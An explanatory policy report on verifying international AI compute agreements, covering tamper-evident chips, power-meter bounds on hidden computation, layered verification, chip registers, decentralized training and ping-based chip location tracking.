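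A tamper-proof chip resists interference or stops working when it detects any, whereas a tamper-evident chip only has to show afterward that someone has interfered with it. Tamper evidence may be enough against a covert adversary, because visible tampering would end the adversary's appearance of compliance. Baker and colleagues therefore treat tamper-evident secure boot as the minimum for verification inside the chip, as long as inspectors examine a random sample.

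The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on how reliably they can recognize tampering. Suppose a state has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors always recognize tampering, checking 230 random chips gives them a 90% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If they recognize it only half the time, they need to check 460. If the tampering leaves no trace, no sample is large enough. Most of the effort should therefore go into testing the seals and enclosures against expert attackers before a treaty depends on them.

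A tamper-evident chip can support claims only about past behavior. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that their auditable processor for AI chips could also support claims about future behavior, and they see international agreements as its most distinctive use. Such a processor could block unapproved work on the chip. A promise about future behavior is believable only if the hardware resists tampering, because inspectors who discover damage a month later can't stop a run that has already finished. The processor would also let whoever approves the work switch off another country's chips, and fear of hidden switches is already an obstacle to far milder measures. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which the Prover issues its own permits and the Verifier can see them but not veto them.

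### Whether anyone can vouch for the chip

All of this assumes that the chip does what its designer claims. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, points out that hidden malicious circuits are mainly a risk during design and manufacturing, while leaks through a chip's physical behavior are mainly a risk once it is in use. A Verifier who inspects only finished chips in datacenters is therefore too late to prevent some of the worst problems, such as hidden circuits.

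Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest obstacle to using trusted execution environments for treaties. Outsiders can check software by reading the source code, building the program themselves and comparing the result with what a machine is running, but chip designs are mostly secret and buyers can't watch the factory. However, OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish designs for security chips or for security components inside larger chips, and some Chromebook laptops already contain such hardware. An open design lets both sides look for flaws, but they still have to establish that the factory built exactly that design.

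Specialists can check this by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope, and reconstructing the circuit from the images. This destroys the chip, so they can inspect only samples. It is also slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features measured in nanometers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning different layers on different copies of the chip, or by examining only the part that handles security. They cite research suggesting that a targeted examination may even find sabotage in the analog properties of a circuit. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is much more pessimistic about detecting changes to the silicon's impurities. A treaty shouldn't rely on the more optimistic view until someone has tested the methods on chips that a capable opponent has sabotaged.

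In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed countermeasures against chip sabotage at each stage from design to manufacturing and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several and applying the strictest to the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. Neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets could help overcome the industry's secrecy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats their review as a reason to do without jointly trusted processors. The sabotage could be in licensed design components, the silicon or the packaging, and nobody can patch these after delivery.

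The low-level software might be easier to check than the hardware. A hypervisor, the program that separates the systems running on one machine, can have as few as tens of thousands of lines of code. Linux has millions, and researchers have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Software as small as a hypervisor might be feasible to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers published seL4, the first industrial-strength operating system with such a proof.

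Equipment outside the AI chip is easier to secure because the Verifier can buy it from suppliers it trusts and choose simple parts over fast ones. AI chips must compete on speed, and one hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is difficult to convince manufacturers to give up performance for security. To reassure the Prover that these devices aren't being used to spy, Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published designs and that the Prover be allowed to scan every device and take some apart.

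Signatures also have to stay secure for as long as inspectors rely on them, which may be a decade if they question old records after a chip has been retired. In 2026 this became harder to guarantee, partly because AI models got better at exploiting software flaws, including those in programs that protect keys. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in this ability. AI has also begun to weaken some of the mathematics behind signatures. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one result that bypasses older protections on signatures. An Anthropic model found a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which underlie several newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. In *Initial Assessment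 of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded that the algorithm does not break the US standards, which include the signature method ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve. It would therefore be risky for a treaty to rely on chips with a single signature method fixed in their silicon. It would be safer for each chip to sign with two methods based on different mathematics, and for the parties to re-sign old records before either method fails.

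### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable avoids many of these problems because the chip's owner does not control it. Each operation uses energy, so the total energy used puts an upper limit on how much computation took place. The owner declares what work the chip did, and the Verifier checks whether the measured energy matches.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is when the owner wants to mislead the Verifier. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. But the energy an operation uses isn't fixed. It depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the owner controls and the meter can't detect. The same reading is therefore consistent with many different amounts of computation.

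Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. At β = 0.1, the owner might have hidden work equal to a tenth of the chip's capacity. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster than the declared one.

The bound is the smaller of two quantities:

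β = min [ *h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*ₕ + Δ*P*/(*r*ₕ*F*), (1 − *h*)γ ]

where

- *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses
- *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy that one operation of the declared work might take
- *r*ₕ is the lowest energy that one hidden operation might take
- Δ*P* is the uncertainty about the power the chip draws for everything except computing
- *F* is the chip's top speed in the declared format
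- γ is how many times faster the chip could run the hidden work's format.

The first quantity is the amount of computation that the unexplained energy could power, and the second is the amount that would fit into the time the declared work leaves free. A busier chip has more unexplained energy but less free time, so the bound is highest when the chip is moderately busy.

The team measured these values on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, with 16-bit numbers as the declared format. Each operation of the declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the hidden operation that needed the least energy used 0.51. The uncertainty about other power use was 41.2 watts. The chip's top speed in the declared format is 312 trillion operations per second, and γ is 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip. The first quantity is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51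 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312), and the second is 0.58 × 2, both about 1.16. Even if the meter showed nothing unusual, the chip could therefore be doing hidden work at up to about 1.16 times its top speed in the declared format.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that no real program may reach, because it combines the least favorable value of every unknown. To measure how much work a cheat could actually hide, the team compared pairs of runs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity. The true worst case for this kind of chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be far too high for a treaty.

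Additional information lowers the limit considerably. Each row below assumes everything in the rows above it.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Energy reading and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
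| The chip's other power use is that of a chip already at work | 0.059 |

These steps depend on strong conditions. Repeating the declared work helps only if the Verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for observing it is ready for use. Without one, the limit stays at about 1. The largest later reduction assumes that the cheat's operations use at least as much energy as layers of a real language model, which took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. The operations that used the least energy in the team's measurements were multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing. The assumption is reasonable for training, but the team measured only two configurations and doesn't claim that all useful work uses as much energy.

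If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think someone training a frontier model would probably face this limit, because they don't consider training with 8-bit whole numbers practical. But newer chips can train with 8-bit decimal numbers, as Asad and Grunseid did on Nvidia's B200, so the lower figure may not apply to them.

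Even 0.059 is a lot in a large datacenter. If the figure held for 100,000 H100s, the undetected capacity would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days or one of 10²⁶ in less than seven months. The study doesn't extend its results to a whole facility, and its limits could be wider in practice. The team read the energy from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter, couldn't vary the clock speed, and tested only one model of chip. But it used only the total energy, so changes in power over time, or an antenna that picked up the clock speed, might reveal more. For now, a power meter can help test other evidence but isn't enough to verify an agreement by itself.

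### Six layers and four subgoals

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues combine several. They divide verification into four subgoals:

- The Prover's records of its declared work are accurate.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The Prover is not using known clusters for undeclared work.
- The Prover has no undeclared clusters.

If all four subgoals are met, every large use of AI chips complies with the agreement. A state needs to defeat only one of them to cheat, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose the Verifier would catch violations of the first three subgoals 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, but would find an undeclared cluster only 30% of the time. A state that knew this would build an undeclared cluster, and better checks on records would not raise the 30% chance of catching it.

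Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals. Each of their six layers could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | Evidence about known clusters | Evidence about undeclared clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates for each job | Chips that refuse unapproved work | Suppliers the Verifier doesn't trust |
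| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips | Tracking of chips from the factory onward | Strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Total computation, compared with re-runs of declared work | Sealed servers that refuse unapproved work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from developers and technicians | Reports from builders and suppliers | Small, loyal groups |
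| Interviews | Admissions or contradictions | Admissions or contradictions | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The first three layers are mostly unbuilt, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research makes substantial progress. The last three could start soon. A whistleblower program might let employees see part of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and earn a reward for reporting a violation. Interviewers could keep to an agreed list of topics to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned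 of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own work.

These human layers work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the datacenters. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a cluster is doing, which will weaken this protection.

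### How far the layers add up

If the layers are independent, their chances of detection combine quickly. With *n* layers that each detect a certain violation with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one detects it is

*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

To use invented figures, six layers of verification that each have a 50% chance of catching cheating would together have a 98% chance. At 30% each, they would have an 88% chance. This is a good reason to prefer several different imperfect methods over a single excellent one. More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer wrongly accuses an honest state 1% of the time, six layers together do so about 6% of the time, so the parties need an agreed way to respond.

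The formula fails if one cause can defeat several layers at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state can defeat all six. The overall chance of detection is then 0.8 × 98%, or 79%. Ten layers would raise it only to 79.9%, and no number of layers could raise it above 80%. Removing a shared weakness is therefore better than adding another layer.

A single government can easily cause several layers of verification to fail together. It decides who works at the site, who may speak to inspectors and what happens to the families of those who do. If it assigns secret work to a few trusted people, it weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so the two layers may offer little more protection than one. It also controls the building where the sensors are, and may have power over the company that made the chips. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but that may overstate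 the layers' independence within a closed state.

Layers can also strengthen one another. Getting around a technical check requires several people, any of whom might reveal it. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. If deceiving one layer takes 30 people, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 45%. In a country where fear reduces each person's chance to 0.2%, the total falls to 6%, so potential whistleblowers add less to the same technical check there.

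The Verifier should therefore choose layers that depend on different people and institutions. The Prover has less control over a sensor the Verifier built or a foreign intelligence service than over a chip made by its own industry or an interview with its own employee. But the sensor and the intelligence service are both vulnerable if the Prover's staff guard the sensor and the service can't reach the site. A realistic estimate of the chance of detection would count only the layers left after one government had disabled all it could in a single effort.

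### Chips outside the register

Five of the six layers depend mainly on knowing where the chips are, or at least who works with them. Inspectors who sample chips from a register cannot select unregistered ones. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs and some that governments might not be able to locate. The system cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be carried out on these chips.

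A government could now commit a serious violation by hiding a very small fraction of the world's AI chips. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs about 10²² FLOP in a year. The following figures compare the number of hidden chips needed to finish a training run in a year with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Size of training run | Hidden H100s needed | Share of the 2025 stock |
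|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,060 | 0.005% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,600 | 0.05% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 53,000 | 0.26% |

To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the register would have to account for more than 99.9% of all AI computing power. If the total triples in a year, the same 10,600 chips will be less than 0.02% of it. Old sales records are unlikely to be that accurate, and smuggling has made them less accurate.

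To build the register, Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge, and would exempt owners of small numbers of chips. This looks achievable for new chips because so few factories make them. The Verifier could compare a factory's output with the chips that appear in datacenters or reach the end of their lives. But a half-percent error in counting a year's output of 10 million chips would be 50,000 chips, almost enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in a year.

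For older chips, governments would have to reconstruct the chain of owners. Baker and colleagues think this may work for many of them. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips by a certain date might help, since any undeclared chip found later would then be a violation, whatever it had been used for. The amnesty wouldn't help against a state that had been setting chips aside before the treaty.

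The alternative to tracking chips is to look for secret datacenters. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips because hidden sites may be hard to detect, many small sites can increasingly work as one, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The size of a site also affects how easily it can be found. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,600 H100s need about 15 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the demand of a 100,000-chip site. Satellite images work well for finding the larger site but much less well for the smaller one, especially if its owner has divided it.

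Baker and colleagues list other ways to search, including financial audits, records from companies that supply cooling and power equipment, and inspections of datacenters during construction to check for hidden rooms. They think each of these is too easy to evade to count as a layer. The methods may still be worth the money, because evading them requires contractors and officials, and an intelligence service needs only one good source among them.

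Small known sites pose a related problem, because a treaty would probably exempt some of them and a state could try to use many together. For these sites, Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections and an external connection that is fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for efficient training across groups. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the equipment, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The limit wouldn't affect what a group could do alone, so the groups have to stay small.

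A fixed stock of hidden chips soon falls behind the leading models, but better training methods keep increasing the capabilities it can reach. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, hidden chips that need a year to reach a given capability today would need only four months a year from now. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the frontier and give societies time to prepare defenses, and doubt that it can keep any particular capability out of reach forever.

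## Leaving consumers and small developers alone

As better methods reduce the computation a given capability needs, inspectors who want to keep monitoring it have to check smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually they have to inspect university laboratories, small firms and home computers, whose owners never agreed to inspections. A monitoring regime therefore needs a rule about who is exempt that still works as the technology changes.

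### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule would have governments register datacenter chips and ignore gaming cards, so most people would never own a registered chip. Shavit would also exempt individuals who buy datacenter chips, as long as they hold only a small fraction of the total. But enough gaming cards together can match datacenter chips. Baker and colleagues equate 100 gaming cards with 33 H100s.

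The speed of the links between chips is a better reason to exempt gaming cards. At the speeds Shavit compares, sending 10 gigabytes takes about 0.01 seconds on an H100 and 0.16 on an RTX 4090, and a large training run repeats such exchanges constantly. Shavit suggests also exempting datacenter chips used for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would be prohibitively burdensome, if their connections are too restricted for large-scale training. He leaves open how an inspector would later verify how a datacenter had connected its chips.

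A compute threshold exempts anyone who does less than a set amount of computation, whatever hardware they use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists laws that work this way. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is stricter, but still far beyond what small owners can reach. The table assumes that chips run at 30% of their top speed and that a gaming card is a third as fast as an H100.

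| Owner | Hardware | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1 gaming card | 3 × 10²¹ | 3,000 years |
| University laboratory | 100 H100s | 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| Small firm | 500 H100s | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Large developer | 3,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |

Lower thresholds can cover the developers in the middle rows of the table. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ten H100s could reach in a year. The laboratory in the table would need a year to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

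Baker and colleagues call AI development "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. The bottom row of the table shows about the smallest case that fits their definition, so the definition currently starts near the European threshold.

They give several reasons for stopping there. Large-scale work carries risks of its own and takes so many resources that checking it is practical. Checking smaller work would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also need more precise methods, because random samples and approximate measurements can't easily distinguish a small violation from noise. They think it may be practical to start much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. They acknowledge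 that the exemption leaves a risk, because a frontier model may be dangerous even when someone uses it on a small scale.

### Why the line moves

Cheaper chips add to the effect of better algorithms. Rahman uses estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.37 times more computation per dollar each year. Together, these gains make a given capability about four times cheaper annually. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.4 million in three years. The university laboratory in the table now needs ten years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In three years, better algorithms alone could let it match the result of that run in under five months on its existing chips.

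Baker and colleagues define scale by the high-end chips of the day because consumer hardware also improves, and today's industrial computing power may later be in people's homes. Their threshold therefore rises as chips get faster, which keeps small owners exempt but also lets older frontier capabilities fall below the threshold. A government that wanted to control one particular capability would have to lower its threshold every year instead. It can't permanently protect small users and also contain a fixed capability, and much of the dispute over surveillance is about which of these goals to give up.

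No threshold on training can control who runs a model once it has been copied. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone with those cards and a copy of the model can run it at home, however much computation its training took. Shavit excludes the spread of finished models from the scope of his design.

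### Training over the internet

An exemption based on link speed works only if slow connections prevent large training runs. They do with the ordinary method, in which copies of the model at different sites must exchange their corrections after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years over a home connection uploading 60 megabits per second.

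DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of that traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes, which cuts communication about 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. Other methods compress the changes or split the model so that each computer holds only a few layers.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking their own datacenters from volunteers pooling their computers over the internet. Only volunteer training threatens the exemption for consumers, and the best evidence from it so far came in 2026.

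*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and could join or leave at any time. The run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. For the same raw computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized system of H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained centrally. The run was small, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the network would need about 42 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

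*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. But each participant used eight B200s, which are datacenter chips, so a register of such chips would still have covered them.

Efficiency tends to fall as more sites join. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests a run would need six times as much computation as a centralized one, although nobody has tested it at that size.

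The usual reply to worries about decentralized training is that few owners hold enough chips for it to matter. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own datacenters that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites, each of which would still be enormous. Monitoring such a run wouldn't affect consumers.

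The reply holds for volunteers at the frontier but not at low thresholds. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, it could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the European threshold but only 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Payment might attract more hardware than goodwill does. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough for a frontier run if it were AI hardware. The compute used in decentralized runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that these networks will catch up this decade. Neither of the 2026 runs exceeded the range it had reported for 2025.

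Reinforcement learning could make the problem harder, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which scattered machines can do with little communication. INTELLECT-2, a decentralized project, used more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

Rahman concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using clusters too small for any proposed registration rule, though at considerable extra cost. He rejects limits on internet speed as a remedy because they would have to hold household connections far below current levels and would be politically unpalatable. He favors chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, and a requirement that owners register clusters whose total memory exceeds a limit. All three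 measures could exempt households, but a low memory limit would require more universities and small firms to register.

Regulators might also be able to hold the organizer responsible instead of the volunteers. Anyone could offer a computer to the *Agora* run, but the organizing company, Pluralis Research, operated a single program that admitted each machine and assigned it a part of the model. A law could require whoever operates such a program to report large runs. But the software is public, so someone else could start a network without telling anyone.

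### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Graphics cards were in short supply, and the company wanted to keep them available for gamers. The card's firmware worked with its driver, the software a computer uses to control it, to detect mining and slow it down. Shavit cites the limit as a precedent for the firmware controls he proposes for datacenter chips.

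The limit soon failed because in March Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that lacked it. The company restored the limit in later software and extended it to other cards, but miners kept finding partial ways around it. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer served a purpose.

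The episode suggests that policing AI on home computers would be difficult. Mining Ethereum was one fixed, repetitive calculation, whereas AI training relies on matrix multiplication, which games and finished AI models also use. A limit on training could therefore slow down ordinary users while skilled ones removed it. Consumers also have reason to worry, because one company restricted what buyers could do with their own cards without needing a new law.

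### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics of compute monitoring fear that it would lead to mass surveillance and let governments decide which AI models may exist. If people come to rely on AI for work and information, a state that licenses every powerful model could refuse to license those that generate criticism of it or help its opponents.

Supporters respond to the surveillance charge by saying that the design is limited. Shavit's inspectors look only at datacenter chips, so they can't see a program on someone's laptop. He adds that the system depends on the continuing consent of those it monitors, as arms control treaties do. He thinks the public should worry more about private companies that hold huge numbers of chips without meaningful oversight.

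Leaving consumers and small developers alone is a good answer to the claim that the design itself spies on citizens. It does little to address the concern about licensing, since a government could control every frontier model without inspecting anyone's home. The point about consent is also weaker within a country than between countries, because a company or university can't opt out of its own government's laws the way a state can leave a treaty.

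Critics reply that the limits may not last, and they can cite the supporters' own papers. Shavit says that his system may have to guarantee less if the open problems in its design can't be solved. A government in a hurry could build the monitoring and leave out the cryptography. Shavit also expects regulators to compensate for better algorithms by extending enforcement to smaller quantities of specialized chips. He suggests that if training on consumer chips became practical, governments might regulate fast network switches or add monitoring hardware to the consumer chips.

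Scher and Thiergart warn that even small progress in distributed training could require "very invasive monitoring". Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but that a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The smaller site draws about as much power as a mid-size business. There are millions of those, so searching electricity records for such sites would mean examining many ordinary firms. Two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work.

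The critics are right that a government determined to contain a fixed capability would face steady pressure to widen its searches. But expansion isn't inevitable, because a regime built on Baker and colleagues' definition would stop covering older capabilities. It is harder to know whether a government would accept that once small clusters could produce a dangerous capability.

### Guardrails against abuse

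Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. Their main protection against these risks is a narrow scope, combined with technology that keeps models and data confidential. Monitoring devices in datacenters could also stay disconnected from the internet, so they couldn't easily send data out or receive a command to sabotage the chips.

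Even people who own no AI chips have a stake in verification, because records of how companies run their models can contain users' requests. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting these records after as little as a few days if checks find no discrepancy, keeping them encrypted in the owner's own country, and exempting small data owners from storage. Deleting records early limits what a thief or a curious official could find, but leaves inspectors less time to question an old record.

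Governments can also choose rules that need less information. To enforce a cap on how many chips each party owns, a Verifier needs only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters. It doesn't have to learn what anyone used the chips for. Such a cap would be cruder than a rule on dangerous models, since it would restrict harmless work too.

The greatest danger comes from hardware that can enforce a rule as well as check it, for instance by blocking unapproved work. Baker and colleagues propose that several parties must approve any enforcement action by such hardware. If five governments each held a key, and a chip shut down only if three of them signed the order, no government could disable a rival's chips alone or with one ally.

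The protection depends on whether the chip keeps running when nobody signs. In some designs, a chip works only if it regularly receives a new license. If three of the five governments had to sign each license, any three could shut the chip down by refusing, and if all five had to sign, any one could. Requiring more signatures makes a shutdown order harder to abuse but a license easier to withhold, so a chip that keeps running by default is safer.

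Shared keys protect governments from one another much better than they protect citizens, because five governments that all wanted to monitor smaller computers could agree to do it. Only domestic law could stop them, through statutory exemptions that courts are willing to enforce and, in the United States, perhaps through constitutional limits on compelled speech. Manufacturers could add a physical obstacle by leaving the logging and licensing features out of consumer chips, so that governments couldn't switch them on.

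## The fight over chip location tracking

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to be able to tell whether their advanced AI chips have ended up in a forbidden country. It is the closest thing so far to a real test of verification through chips, though a mild one, because it concerns only where a chip is and not what it computes. It therefore doesn't involve weights, training data or users' requests. Chipmakers and China objected anyway, and the bill was still awaiting final votes 19 months after its introduction.

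### How many chips go missing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise wrote the report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

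The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but that is only a minimum. Feldgoise says researchers don't know whether 50% or 90% of the trade remains hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

If the 450,000 chips were each as fast as an H100, they would make up about 2% of the computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. At 30% of top speed, they could do the equivalent of eight Grok 4 training runs in a year, though they are probably scattered among many owners. A register that missed this many chips could not rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

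Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and any of them can divert a shipment. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced likely routes through purchases by universities and through resellers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has few people to investigate such routes. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers in the packaging can't show where the servers go after someone unpacks them.

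### How a ping limits distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it would for attestation, and sends it back. The server measures the delay. Because signals travel at a limited speed, the delay sets a maximum distance:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *t* is the round-trip time, *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could sign the number, and *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip travel therefore allows up to 100 kilometers of distance.

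If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber, or 17 over a radio link at the full speed of light. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore considers the method harder to fake than satellite positioning, although it is much less precise.

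The limit is looser in practice because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit, so the servers need to be fairly close to the chips. An unsigned paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and puts the median error below 100 kilometers, depending on how densely the servers are spaced. That is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from Hong Kong, but barely enough to tell Hanoi from China, because Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border and half of all errors are larger than the median.

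The method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which would take too long.

A missing response is harder to interpret than a late one, because the chip may be broken or a smuggler may be keeping it offline. A large site has dozens of hardware failures a day, and if even a few of them cause chips to stop responding, investigators will have to distinguish smuggled chips from broken ones.

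Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. An opponent of the bill writing in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, described reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pings can't detect remote use, and the Commerce Department has written separate rules for it.

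### The alternatives and what they cost

The bill's options are pinging, facility inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation is a written assurance without the cryptographic protection of a report signed by a chip.

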